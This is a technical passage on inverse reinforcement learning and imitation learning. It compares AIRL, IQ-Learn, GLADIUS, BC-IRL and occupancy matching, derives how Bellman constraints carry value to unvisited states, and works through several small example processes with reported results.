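A state-only reward is the same for every action in a state, so differences between scores come entirely from the successors. This suits tasks where the aim is to reach certain places. It fails at the last step of our example, where nothing follows and the two actions would tie even in demonstrated states. A state-only reward also does not remove the ambiguity about levels in every environment. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) tries to learn a state-only reward g and a potential h from the combined score g(s) + γh(s') − h(s). According to Kang, this recovers the true reward, up to a constant, only under four conditions:

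- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Transitions are deterministic.
- The states are sufficiently connected, and the data cover them.
- The adversarial training reaches an exact solution.

Garg and colleagues also offer a state-only variant of IQ-Learn. It averages over the learner's actions rather than the expert's, so its penalty covers non-expert actions, but only in states the expert visits.

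The last restriction is an anchor action, whose reward the learner knows in each state. In the X and Y example, suppose staying has reward 0 in both states. Starting from the log-probability reward, the potential in X must satisfy −0.22 + Φ(X) − 0.9Φ(X) = 0, which gives Φ(X) = 2.23. The same calculation gives Φ(Y) = 16.09. Moving from X to Y must then have reward −13.86, and moving back must have reward 13.86. If moving has reward 0 instead, staying has reward 0.73 in X and −0.73 in Y. Both reward functions explain the same behaviour, so recovering the true one requires knowing the anchor's true reward. In a standard economics example about replacing bus engines, this means knowing the price of a new engine.

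This calculation used the expert's action probabilities in both states, but the learner has none for G2 at step 1. Anchoring stumbling at 0 fixes its score at 0.69 but does not restrict the score for advancing. An objective that also lowered V₁(G2) would push the score for advancing down without limit. The learner would then always stumble, which is worse than a tie.

### Estimators that add a Bellman condition to likelihood

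Kang and colleagues build their method on an anchor action. They minimise the average, over the expert's data, of

−log π_Q(a|s) + 1{a = a_s} (r(s,a_s) + γE[V(s')] − Q(s,a_s))².

The indicator 1{a = a_s} equals 1 when the expert takes the anchor action a_s and 0 otherwise. The likelihood term determines the differences between scores in each state, and the squared Bellman error determines their level. Neither term contains an unknown reward.

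The expectation over next states is hard to estimate because the data contain only one next state for each recorded transition. Using that single sample inside the square adds γ² times the variance of V(s') to the error. Since this variance depends on Q, minimising the sum gives the wrong answer. The GLADIUS algorithm trains a second network to predict the average next value and uses it to subtract the extra variance.

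The experiment uses the bus-engine problem. In each period, a manager either maintains an engine, at a cost equal to its mileage on a scale from 1 to 20, or replaces it for 5. After maintenance, the mileage rises by 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and replacement resets it to 1. Each trajectory covers 100 periods, and the discount factor is 0.95. The table gives the average percentage error of the estimated rewards. Rust's method, a classical baseline, also received the exact transition probabilities and the correct form of the cost function.

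| Expert trajectories | GLADIUS | IQ-Learn | Behaviour cloning | Rust's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.44 | 114.13 | 80.55 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 112.98 | 72.17 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 0.12 | 119.18 | 46.45 | 0.40 |

IQ-Learn's error stays above 100% even with a hundred times more data. This would be expected if its objective does not identify the reward, since more data cannot distinguish between rewards that the objective scores equally. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because GLADIUS uses a known anchor reward and IQ-Learn's objective has no term for one.

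The same experiment includes a small test outside the data, because the 1,000-trajectory sample contained no maintenance decisions at mileages 9 and 10. The true rewards there are −9 and −10, and GLADIUS estimated −8.50 and −9.36. Rust's method was closer, at −9.11 and −10.12, because it assumes that cost rises linearly with mileage. GLADIUS had no Bellman error to minimise at those mileages, so its estimates depended on how its neural network extrapolated.

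Kang and colleagues' guarantee covers only states that the expert reaches with positive probability. They also assume a soft expert, who takes every action with positive probability, so with unlimited data the expert would eventually visit every state that any policy can reach. Reachable states are therefore missing from the data only because the sample is finite. A deterministic expert violates the soft-expert assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies.

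GLADIUS's better reward estimates did not improve its imitation of the expert. On Lunar Lander, a simple simulated control task, it reached 107% of the expert's return from one trajectory, against 103% for behaviour cloning and 84% for IQ-Learn. With 15 trajectories, all three scored between 106% and 108%. On another task, Cartpole, all three matched the expert throughout. Kang and colleagues had predicted that cloning would do best because imitation needs only the likelihood term. The results support only the weaker conclusion that the Bellman term made little difference on these tasks, since most of the gaps are small compared with the variation between episodes.

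Van der Laan and colleagues do the two steps separately. They first train a classifier to predict the expert's action, which gives the log-probability reward. They then find the potential that makes the average reward in each state zero under a chosen reference distribution over actions. If that distribution always picks the same action, the action becomes an anchor with reward zero, and in the X and Y example this gives the potentials 2.23 and 16.09 found above. The equation for the potential is linear, so ordinary regression can solve it in roughly log n rounds for n recorded transitions.

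The guarantee requires data wherever an agent following the reference distribution would go in the long run. Each state-action pair's share of the data must be at least some fixed fraction of its share of that agent's visits. If stumbling were the reference action in our example, the agent would spend its time in B, which the expert never visits, so the condition would fail. The theory also requires a regression model that can represent the result of every round exactly, and bounded log-probabilities, which excludes deterministic experts.

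In gridworlds (small simulated mazes), the method recovered score differences more accurately than a standard maximum-entropy algorithm. Its average error was 0.017, compared with 0.27 for the baseline, on an 8-by-8 grid, and 0.23 compared with 0.83 when the true reward was nonlinear and the baseline could represent only linear rewards. Both methods received the true transition probabilities. However, the experiment does not test the Bellman step, because under the soft policy, differences between scores in a state depend only on the action probabilities, which come from the classifier. The other reported measures compare policies, so they also depend only on the classifier.

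### Rewards that peak at the demonstrations

A restriction or penalty can select a reward that explains the expert but is of little use elsewhere. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this by learning a reward, discarding the policy and training a new policy on the reward from new starting points. In the paper's simplest task, a point moves across a plane towards a goal at the centre. From four demonstrations, AIRL learned an X-shaped reward that was high along the demonstrated paths and uniformly low elsewhere, so new policies that started away from those paths received almost no guidance.

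BC-IRL instead trains a policy on the current reward, measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's in the demonstrated states, and changes the reward to reduce that difference. The policy explores while it trains, so the reward has to be useful away from the demonstrations too. In the point task, this produced a reward that rose towards the goal from every direction. From the new starting points, the average squared distance to the goal at the end was 0.04, compared with 0.53 for AIRL.

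The harder test used Fetch, a simulated robot arm with seven joints, and 100 demonstrations of reaching for points in a cube with 0.2-metre sides. A trial succeeded if the hand came within 0.1 metres of its target in 20 steps. With targets like those in the demonstrations, policies trained with BC-IRL succeeded in 100% of trials and those trained with AIRL in 96%. Szot and colleagues then widened the cube to 0.55 metres and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The success rates were 76% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL, or 78% and 34% when they excluded the original region so that all starts and goals were new. Cloned policies, which received no further training, succeeded in 35% of trials in the wider cube and 39% in the new region. These are averages over three training runs, and BC-IRL's results varied considerably between runs.

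AIRL's reward in the point task was still useful with more training. When Szot and colleagues trained the new policy for three times as long, its final squared distance fell from 0.53 to 0.08. All four demonstrations ended at the goal, so the reward had a peak there. More exploration was needed to find that peak because the reward in the surrounding states did not guide the policy towards it.

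## How the constraint carries value from demonstrated to unvisited states

A bound on the implied reward, added to IQ-Learn's objective, follows directly from trying to match the expert's occupancy in total variation. The derivation also shows why this bound makes an action's score in an unvisited state depend on where the action leads.

### From matching occupancies to a constrained Q-function

Let d̂_h(s,a) be the share of recordings in which the expert is in state s and takes action a at step h. Xu, Li and colleagues study a learner that chooses its policy to minimise

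Σ_h Σ_{s,a} |d_h(s,a) − d̂_h(s,a)|,

where d_h is the policy's own occupancy. This is twice the total variation distance, added up over the steps.

A reward enters through a simple fact about absolute values: |x| is the largest value that r·x can take when r lies between −1 and 1. Applying this to every term turns the problem into

min over π, max over r of Σ_h (E_data[r_h(s,a)] − E_π[r_h(s,a)]), with every r_h(s,a) between −1 and 1.

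Here E_data is an average over the recorded pairs at step h. For a given policy, the best reward is +1 on pairs that are more common in the data than in the learner's behaviour, and −1 on pairs that are less common.

The next step is to swap the minimum and the maximum. This needs some care because the distance is not a convex function of the policy. Xu, Li and colleagues show this with a process in which the expert takes the right action twice in a row. If the learner takes it with probability x the first time and y the second, the distance is 4 − 2x − 2xy, which is non-convex because of the product xy. The swap is valid if the learner chooses an occupancy instead of a policy. The flow conditions are linear, so any average of two occupancies is also an occupancy. The expression inside the min and max is linear in the occupancy and linear in the reward, so by the minimax theorem the order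 does not affect the result.

After the swap, the learner's part is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. For a fixed reward, the best policy earns E[V₁(s₁)], the average optimal value of the starting state. What remains is to choose the reward that maximises Σ_h E_data[r_h(s,a)] − E[V₁(s₁)]. Each reward has exactly one optimal Q-function, so one can replace r_h(s,a) by the implied reward Q_h(s,a) − E[V_{h+1}(s')]. The problem becomes

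maximise Σ_h E_data[Q_h(s,a) − E[V_{h+1}(s')]] − E[V₁(s₁)]

subject to −1 ≤ Q_h(s,a) − E[V_{h+1}(s')] ≤ 1 at every step, state and action.

V_h(s) is the maximum of Q_h(s,a) over actions, and the value after the last step is zero. Only the constraint is new, since the objective is IQ-Learn's without a penalty, written for a fixed horizon and a hard maximum.

Scores outside the data still enter the objective only through state values, so lowering the implied reward of an unrecorded pair never makes the objective worse. Some best solution therefore has an implied reward of −1 at every unrecorded pair, which gives

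Q_h(s,a) = −1 + E[V_{h+1}(s')].

The −1 is the same for all actions in an unvisited state, so the ranking of those actions depends only on their successor states. The same formula applies to actions the expert didn't choose in demonstrated states, so a harmless detour there can now score above a fatal step.

The constraint can carry value back over several steps. Suppose every recorded pair has an implied reward of 1, every other pair has −1, and ten steps remain. An action that lets the learner rejoin the recorded behaviour after one step off it, and stay there, is worth −1 + 9 = 8. If rejoining takes three steps, the action is worth −3 + 7 = 4. If the learner can never rejoin, the action is worth −10. Each extra step away lowers the value by 2, because it replaces a reward of 1 with −1.

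Calculating E[V_{h+1}(s')] at an unrecorded state-action pair requires either the transition probabilities or experience of what happens there. Recordings alone do not contain this information, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' offline result for the same objective.

### Why other distances lose the lower limit

IQ-Learn also starts from occupancy matching but ends up without the constraint. *Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) derives IQ-Learn from a general problem in which a learner chooses an occupancy subject to the flow conditions. Each condition has a Lagrange multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it, and these multipliers are the Q-values. IQ-Learn is the special case in which the environment's reward is zero and the learner must stay close to the expert's occupancy.

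The distances differ in how heavily they penalise probability that the learner puts on pairs missing from the data. The sum of absolute differences has a penalty of 1 per unit of probability, which produces the lower limit of −1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Ho and Ermon's adversarial method uses, the penalty is log 2, or about 0.69. The χ²-divergence has an infinite penalty, but this removes the lower limit on the implied reward, which is how IQ-Learn ends up with tied actions.

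### The three-state example

In the two-step example, stumbling leads to B, and G2 at step 1 does not appear in the recordings. The cloned policy chooses at random there, which gives an imitation gap of 0.5.

Now take the reward that is +1 on the recorded pairs and −1 everywhere else. At step 2, the good states are worth 1 and B is worth −1. The scores at step 1 follow:

| State and action at step 1 | Implied reward | Value of next state | Q |
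|---|---|---|---|
| G1, advance | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| G1, stumble | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| G2, advance | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| G2, stumble | −1 | −1 | −2 |

In G2 at step 1, advancing scores 0 and stumbling scores −2, although the recordings contain neither action there. If the step-2 values stay the same, lowering the score for advancing to −2 would imply a reward of −2 − 1 = −3, which the constraint forbids.

We can check that this is a best solution by comparing the two versions of the problem. The recorded pairs earn 1 at each step, for a total of 2, and the average starting value is (2 + 0)/2 = 1, so the constrained objective is 2 − 1 = 1.

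On the other side, Xu, Li and colleagues calculate the occupancy distance for a learner that advances from G2 at step 1 with probability β and otherwise copies the expert. At step 1 the distance is 1 for every β, because no recording starts in G2 but half of the learner's episodes do. At step 2 the learner is in B with probability ½(1 − β), and it falls short of the data by ¼(1 − β) in each good state. These differences add up to 1 − β, so the total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1, where it also equals 1. No reward can raise the constrained objective above the smallest possible distance, so both solutions are optimal.

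The learner that matches occupancies therefore always advances from G2 and has an imitation gap of 0. The distance at step 2, not step 1, favours advancing, because stumbling would put the learner in a state the expert never visits. In the constrained Q-function, this information appears as a difference in value between B and the good states.

In this example, the recordings visit G1 and G2 equally often at step 2, just as an expert would. Matching the data there therefore also recovers the expert's action at the last step, though this does not hold in general.

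### How adversarial imitation produces the same effect

Adversarial imitation has no explicit Bellman constraint, but its reinforcement-learning step has the same effect. In each round of Xu, Li and colleagues' version, the learner first finds an optimal policy for the current reward by working backwards from the last step. The algorithm then raises the reward on state-action pairs that are more common in the data than in the learner's behaviour, lowers it on pairs that are less common, and clips the result to between −1 and 1.

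The learned reward alone may not distinguish the two actions in G2. Both have a reward of −1 in the table above, so a learner that chose the action with the higher immediate reward would have to guess. The backward calculation adds the value of the next state, which makes advancing the better action.

To show how the clipping matters, we assume that all rewards start at zero and each update is 0.01 times the difference between the two occupancies. We count the two actions in B as one because they do the same thing. We also assume that the learner stumbles from G2 at step 1 whenever the two actions tie, and otherwise advances.

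In round 1, the learner stumbles from G2. The algorithm lowers the rewards for stumbling and for being in B, and raises the rewards in the good states at step 2. Advancing is now better, so the learner advances in rounds 2 to 4. But no one in the recordings advances from G2 at step 1 either, so the algorithm lowers the reward for advancing too. By round 5, that reward has fallen so far that the learner stumbles again.

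This continues until the reward for advancing reaches its lower limit of −1. The learner stumbles from G2 in 81 of the first 281 rounds and in none after that. Without the limit, the reward would keep falling and the learner would keep repeating its mistake.

The algorithm outputs a policy based on the average occupancy over all rounds. After 10,000 rounds, that policy stumbles from G2 with probability 81/10,000, or about 0.8%. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that the averaged policy comes within ε of the smallest possible distance after enough rounds. The required number of rounds grows with the number of state-action pairs, the square of the horizon and 1/ε².

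### Dual Q-DM

Xu, Wang and colleagues developed Dual Q-DM to get the same propagation without an adversarial game. In their primal–dual framework, one version of the problem matches the learner's distribution to the expert's, and the other optimises over a Q-function. In the conference version of their paper, they call the spread of high Q-values through the Bellman constraints "value flow".

The Dual Q-DM paper proves that its method is equivalent to adversarial imitation and can recover the expert's actions in unvisited states. It presents the method as the first known non-adversarial one with a theoretical guarantee that it eliminates compounding errors.

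The total-variation problem derived above has the same main components as Dual Q-DM, but it is a reconstruction based on Xu, Li and colleagues' earlier objective. Dual Q-DM may use a different distance, a soft maximum or another form of the constraint. The limits of −1 and 1 and the numbers in the example come from the reconstruction, not from Dual Q-DM.

The derivation does make the equivalence easier to understand. Adversarial imitation looks for a policy and a reward that are each the best response to the other. The constrained problem looks for the same reward, but represents it by that reward's optimal Q-function and replaces the policy's part of the game with a state value. Swapping the minimum and maximum does not change the optimal objective value. If the equivalence also holds for the solutions, Dual Q-DM should share adversarial imitation's failures, including those in environments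 where actions do not affect the next state.

Formulations with equivalent solutions may not be equally easy to train. The constrained problem has a limit at every step, state and action, and a standard way to enforce these limits is to learn a Lagrange multiplier for each. In the total-variation problem, the multiplier for the lower limit at an unrecorded pair equals the learner's occupancy of that pair. An algorithm that learned these multipliers alongside the Q-function would be solving a max–min problem again, with the multipliers in the role of the policy. Whether a method avoids adversarial training therefore depends on both how it formulates the problem and how it enforces the constraint.

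### More than one Q-function can be best

The constraint leaves an important ambiguity. In the example, suppose the rewards at step 1 are still +1 for advancing from G1 and −1 for advancing from G2, the reward for advancing at step 2 is any number x between −1 and 1, and all other rewards are still −1.

The recorded pairs then earn 1 + x. At step 1, G1 is worth 1 + x and G2 is worth −1 + x, so the average starting value is x. The objective is 1 + x − x = 1 for every x.

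| Reward for advancing at step 2 | Q, advance from G2 at step 1 | Q, stumble from G2 at step 1 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

All three Q-functions satisfy the constraint and attain the maximum, but the last one gives the actions in G2 equal values. It does the same in both good states at step 2, even though the recordings contain the expert's choice there. If the learner breaks ties at random, its expected return is 1.125 and its imitation gap is 0.875, which is worse than the cloned policy's gap of 0.5.

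The ambiguity arises because the matched policy visits each pair at step 2 as often as it appears in the data. The reward for such a pair adds the same amount to the recorded return and the learner's return, so changing it does not affect the objective. The objective fixes a pair's reward only when these frequencies differ, at +1 if the pair appears more often in the data than under the matched policy and −1 if it appears less often. In the example, this fixes only two rewards, those for advancing from G1 and from G2 at step 1.

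More data do not necessarily help. If the recordings reproduced the expert's occupancy exactly, the best attainable distance would be zero, and a Q-function of zero everywhere would attain the maximum, leaving all actions tied in every state. A learner with a finite sample avoids this only because the sample's occupancy differs slightly from the expert's.

Under any best reward, the policy that matches the occupancies must still be one of the optimal policies. In the example, that policy always advances, so no best Q-function can score stumbling above advancing in G2 at step 1. However, the constraint does not always rule out a tie between the two actions.

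One way to resolve the tie is to compute the policy from the matched occupancy instead of the Q-function. The flow conditions are linear, and the absolute differences can be made linear with extra variables, so Xu, Li and colleagues can find the matched occupancy exactly by linear programming. In G2 at step 1, all of the occupancy is on advancing, so there is no tie. The adversarial algorithm does something similar by averaging occupancies over rounds. In the calculation above, its final rewards put advancing only 0.0125 ahead of stumbling in G2, but the averaged policy advances 99.2% of the time.

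A regulariser can also make the solution unique, but its form matters. For example, adding a small penalty on the square of every reward leaves only the smallest of the best rewards: 0.2 for advancing at step 2, −0.4 for stumbling from G2 at step 1 and −0.4 for being in B. Advancing from G2 then scores −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and stumbling scores −0.4 − 0.4 = −0.8. The two actions tie because any positive gap between them would require larger rewards. The matched occupancy still puts almost all of its probability on advancing, so the learner can recover the right action from the occupancy but not from the scores.

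An entropy bonus works better in this example. It gives every available action some probability, so the learner always visits the recorded pairs less often than they appear in the data, and the other pairs more often. The only optimal reward is therefore +1 on recorded pairs and −1 elsewhere. The policy is also unique because it takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where τ is the weight on the entropy bonus. The learner advances from G2 with probability 0.89 when τ is 1 and 0.98 when τ is 0.5. A smaller weight brings the policy closer to the expert's, as long as the weight stays above zero.

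Sikchi and colleagues use strongly convex distances, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount. They rely on this property to show that the constrained and unconstrained versions of their problem have the same optimal solution. Their argument does not apply to the sum of absolute differences, because it consists of straight segments.

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, avoid searching for a single best Q-function. They point out that, without regularisation, IQ-Learn chooses Q to maximise the result of an inner minimisation over policies. That result, as a function of Q, can have sharp corners, where a small change in Q switches the best policy. They say this is why IQ-Learn relies so heavily on regularisation, and that they see no clear way to bound the performance of a policy obtained from that maximisation.

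Their algorithm, SPOIL, improves the policy directly. In each round, it finds the Q-function under which the expert's recorded actions score highest relative to the current policy's actions. It then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by exp(ηQ(s,a)), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. Moulin and colleagues prove a bound on this policy's expected imitation gap, and the proof does not require the Q-functions to converge.

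SPOIL uses a different restriction. It assumes a known class of functions that contains the true Q-function of every policy, such as linear functions of a few features. This class connects the scores in different states, and the algorithm does not use the transition probabilities. If the class allowed every bounded table of scores, the entries for G2 at step 1 would never appear in SPOIL's objective, and the recordings would again not determine the choice there. SPOIL therefore does not need a unique best Q-function, but it can generalise to unvisited states only through the function class.

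## When the expert's action still has the highest value

When the implied reward in an unvisited state s is the same for every action, as in the total-variation solution, only the successor values can separate the actions. The expert's action a* then has the highest value exactly when

E[V(s') | s,a*] > E[V(s') | s,a] for every other action a.

The action gap is γ times the difference between the left side and the largest right side. If the difference is zero, the learner has to break a tie. If it is negative, the learner chooses a different action from the expert.

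The inequality compares averages, so a good chance of returning to the demonstrations does not always give the expert's action the highest value. Suppose the expert's action leads to a demonstrated state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and otherwise to a state worth −10. Its average successor value is 2, so an action that always leads to an unvisited state worth 3 would score higher.

The condition also assumes that the actions have equal rewards. If a constraint only keeps rewards between −1 and 1, the rewards of two actions can differ by up to 2. For given successor values, the expert's action is then certain to have the highest value only if γ times its successor value exceeds γ times that of every other action by more than 2. Matching occupancies rules out some of these rewards but can still leave ties, as the three-state example showed.

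### Processes in which every mistake is final

The condition is easiest to satisfy when a wrong action leads to a trap. Xu, Li and colleagues study a class of processes with "reachable bad absorbing states", which they define as follows:

- Every state is either good or bad.
- In a good state, the expert's action earns 1 and all other actions earn 0. Nothing earns a reward in a bad state.
- The expert's action leads from any good state to every good state with positive probability.
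- Any other action leads from a good state to a bad one.
- An agent in a bad state can only move to bad states.

The two-step example belongs to this class, and so does the larger version with 19 good states and one bad state, where a single recording contains one good state at each step. Suppose the implied reward is 1 for recorded pairs and −1 for all others. An agent that keeps advancing is in the recorded state with probability 1/19, so it earns an average of 1/19 − 18/19 = −17/19 per step. In the bad state it earns −1 per step, so advancing is better by 2/19 for each later step.

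The action gap in an unvisited good state is therefore 2m/19, where m is the number of later steps. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the gap is about 105 at the first step, 0.105 at the second-to-last step and zero at the last step. A learner that always takes the highest-scoring action needs only a positive gap, but a soft policy with an entropy weight of 1 would advance only 53% of the time when the gap is 0.105.

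Xu, Li and colleagues prove for this whole class that, even with only one recording, any policy that minimises the total-variation distance to the data takes the expert's action in every good state, visited or not, at every step except the last.

Their proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Suppose the policy already copies the expert at all steps after h, leaving aside the last one, which needs separate treatment. The policy's choice at step h affects the distance at step h and at every later step. At step h itself, a good state s contributes

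|d̂_h(s) − d_h(s)p| + d_h(s)(1 − p),

where p is the probability of the expert's action, and d̂_h(s) and d_h(s) are the probabilities of the state in the data and under the learner's policy. Raising p lowers the second term at a rate of d_h(s) and raises the first term no faster than that, so p = 1 is always among the best choices. In an unvisited state, d̂_h(s) is zero and the two terms add up to d_h(s) whatever p is. The distance at step h therefore gives no reason to prefer either action there.

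The reason lies in the later steps. If the learner sometimes chooses wrongly, it has some probability b of being in a bad state later. The expert is never in a bad state, so all of b counts towards the distance. The learner's probabilities in the good states add up to only 1 − b, while those in the data add up to 1, so the learner's probability must be lower than the data's in at least one good state.

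If the learner takes the expert's action slightly more often, probability moves out of the bad states and spreads over all the good ones. Some of it reaches the good state that the learner visited too rarely, which reduces the distance there too. The rest may make the learner visit other good states more often than they appear in the data, but this cannot cancel the improvement. The distance therefore falls until the learner always takes the expert's action. The argument needs the third assumption in the list, because otherwise the expert's action might lead only to good states that the learner already visits too often.

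### What the guarantee allows

Copying the expert up to the last step means reaching each state at the last step as often as the expert does. Only the final action can go wrong, and it is worth at most 1. For any number of steps, Xu, Li and colleagues obtain an expected imitation gap of at most

min{1, 2√((|S| − 1)/N)},

where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of expert trajectories. The square root comes from the error in estimating how often the expert is in each state at the last step. With 20 states, it falls below 1 once there are more than 76 trajectories.

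The experiments on the 20-state process agree with the bound. With one trajectory, the matching learner's gap stayed at 0.71 when the episode doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 steps, while the cloned policy's gap rose from 998.87 to 1,998.88.

A short calculation explains both results. At each step, the cloned policy has an 18/19 chance of being in an unvisited state, where it guesses wrongly half the time, so its chance of falling is 9/19. On average, it earns 10/9 points before it falls, however long the episode is. If the matching learner solves the matching problem exactly, it can lose points only at the last step. Choosing wrongly in all 18 unvisited states at that step would lose it 18/19 of a point on average, or about 0.95.

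Additional trajectories made little difference to cloning. With ten, the cloned policy still lost 997.60 of the 1,000 points, while the matching learner's gap fell to 0.55.

An older style of analysis would not have predicted the small gap. It bounds the imitation gap by twice the error in the estimated expert occupancy, summed over all steps. In the 20-state process, this error was 1,894.74 over 1,000 steps, close to its maximum of 2,000. The bound therefore allowed a loss of almost 3,800 points when only 1,000 were available. The older analysis treats the error at each step separately, so it misses how later steps affect earlier choices.

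The class also contains a worst-case process for offline learners, which *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* uses to prove that any offline learner can lose on the order of |S|H²/N points. Each good state except one occurs with probability 1/(N+1) at each step, so there is about a 37% chance that none of the N recordings visits it at a given step. The matching learner loses at most 1 point in the same process because it knows the transition probabilities.

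Practical algorithms find only approximate solutions, and a policy with a small error in the distance could in principle still be dangerous. Xu, Li and colleagues prove that if a policy's distance to the data is within ε of the minimum, this error adds at most 4ε/c to the bound. Here c is the smallest probability, over all pairs of good states and all pairs of steps, of getting from one state to the other after first taking the expert's action. A policy that risks a fall at every step has a very small c over a long episode, so the bound is too large to be useful.

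In the experiments, the ratio ε/c stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 for episodes of 100 to 2,000 steps. This gives a bound of about 2.8 points, which is well above the measured gap but tiny compared with the available reward. The paper leaves open why gradient methods find solutions with such a favourable ratio.

### Does Hopper belong to this class?

Xu, Li and colleagues modelled the class on simulated robots such as Hopper. The table shows their results on Hopper with one expert trajectory, averaged over five training runs. A negative gap means the learner did better than the expert.

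| Steps per episode | Expert's return | Gap, cloning | Gap, matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |

The matching learner's gap does not grow with episode length, as in the 20-state process. With ten trajectories and 1,000 steps, cloning still lost 1,397 points and matching lost 7.

The resemblance is limited because Hopper has continuous states and its learner trains in the simulator instead of using known transition probabilities. The learner also uses neural networks, which can generalise between similar states without the Bellman equation. The 20-state experiment shows that matching can work without such generalisation, but it doesn't show how much each mechanism contributes on Hopper.

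Cloning's poor results are not inevitable either, as Li and colleagues showed by adding weight decay. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also question the usual view that cloning gets much worse over long episodes. In their experiments with likelihood training, the loss relative to the expert did not depend on episode length on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, and did not grow with it on an Atari game. The 20-state process, where one can calculate the cloned policy's loss exactly, is therefore stronger evidence than Hopper that the trap matters.

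### Where successors do not separate the actions

At the last step of an episode, every action has a successor value of zero because nothing follows it. The strict inequality therefore fails there, even in the class where matching works best.

Xu, Li and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to match the distribution over states at an extra step after the last action. A wrong final action then leads to a bad state that the expert never enters, so a learner that matches this distribution recovers the expert's action at every original step. This requires recordings that include the state after the last action.

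The other remedy is to use the cloned policy only for the last step. The gap is then on the order of min{1, |S|/N}, which shrinks faster than the square-root bound as N grows. Without either remedy, cloning has the better guarantee only when N is larger than roughly |S|H⁴, which is about 20 trillion trajectories for 20 states and 1,000 steps.

Two actions can also have the same successors in the middle of an episode. Suppose a warehouse robot can sound its horn at a crossing without affecting where it goes next. The expert always sounds the horn, but one crossing is missing from the recordings. If the off-data reward is the same for both actions, sounding the horn and staying silent have equal value at that crossing, no matter how much value propagates back from the rest of the route.

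Whether the tie matters depends on the true reward. If it depends only on the robot's location, either action is fine. Xu, Li and colleagues note that their analysis extends to processes with several safe actions, as long as the reward depends only on the state. If the horn prevents accidents that the state description leaves out, the learner loses reward each time it stays silent.

In the worst case, no action ever changes the state. Xu, Li and colleagues consider such processes, with a reward of 1 for the expert's action at every step and 0 for any other action. An agent that starts in a state absent from the demonstrations stays there, so the Bellman equation cannot link that state's value to the value of a demonstrated state. Under any policy, the probability of being in a state always equals its starting probability. Matching over H steps therefore becomes H separate one-step problems,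 and later steps no longer influence earlier choices.

Here, matching can go wrong even in demonstrated states. For example, a one-step task might have two equally likely starting states and ten recordings, four from one state and six from the other. A policy that takes the expert's action 80% of the time in the state with four recordings, and always in the other, produces the first state and the expert's action together with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the data. A policy that always takes the expert's action produces that pair with probability 0.5. Both policies have a total distance of 0.2 to the data, so the objective does not distinguish between them, although the 80% policy loses 0.1 points. A cloned policy would copy the expert in both states.

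For this kind of process, Xu, Li and colleagues describe all the best solutions. If a state has starting probability ρ and makes up a smaller share d̂ of the recordings, the learner may take the expert's action there with any probability from d̂/ρ to 1. The worst of these solutions has an expected gap of half the total error in the estimated occupancy. If the learner chooses at random among the solutions, the gap is a quarter of that error. In the hardest cases, this is on the order of

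min{H, H√(|S|/N)}.

The gap thus grows in proportion to the number of steps. Xu, Li and colleagues also prove an upper bound of the same order for all processes with finitely many states and actions, so no such process is worse than this by more than a constant factor. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) gives a separate proof of the H√(|S|/N) upper bound.

The choice of distance makes little difference. Xu, Li and colleagues compared four adversarial methods on two processes, using one expert trajectory each time. The table gives the imitation gaps.

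| Distance | Trap, 100 steps | Trap, 2,000 steps | Disconnected, 100 steps | Disconnected, 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 49.5 | 990.0 |
| Euclidean | 0.58 | 0.58 | 49.5 | 990.0 |
| Largest single difference | 0.80 | 0.74 | 50.1 | 989.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.94 | 0.95 | 49.5 | 990.0 |

The trap process has 20 states and the disconnected one has 100. In the disconnected process, 99 of the 100 states are missing from the single recording, and guessing between two actions in those states loses 0.495 points per step. The total loss is 49.5 points over 100 steps and 990 over 2,000.

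With 100 trajectories, the total-variation learner still lost 18.23 points over 100 steps and 360 over 2,000. Cloning should do about equally well, because 100 trajectories miss 36.6% of the states on average, and guessing in those states loses 18.3 points over 100 steps. Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't help in this process because they are the same for every action.

Xu, Li and colleagues expect such disconnected processes to be rare in practice, but some growth with the horizon is unavoidable in general. They cite *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which gives a lower bound on the order of H|S|/N even for learners that match occupancies with known transition probabilities. This bound does not conflict with the gap of at most 1, because the processes used to derive it do not have the trap structure.

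Xu, Wang and colleagues prove that Dual Q-DM eliminates compounding errors, meaning a gap that grows with the square of the horizon. Their theorem is compatible with a gap that grows linearly in a disconnected process, even though the learner there recovers nothing in unvisited states.

### When another action returns to the data sooner

When actions tie in value, the learner has to guess between them. Sometimes the Bellman constraint instead gives the wrong action a clearly higher value, because it favours returning quickly to demonstrated states when the expert would not.

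Suppose a delivery robot earns 1 point for each step on its route, and an episode lasts ten steps. In 1% of episodes, the robot starts at a side gate. From there, it can reach the route by a footpath, which takes three steps and earns nothing, or by crossing a flowerbed, which takes one step and loses 5 points. The expert takes the footpath because it gives a total of 7 points, while the flowerbed gives −5 + 9 = 4. All the available recordings start on the route, so they contain neither the gate nor the flowerbed.

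With a reward of 1 on recorded pairs and −1 elsewhere, the learner's scores are as follows.

| Action at the gate | True return | Learned Q | Distance to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the footpath | 7 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 0.06 |
| Cross the flowerbed | 4 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 0.02 |

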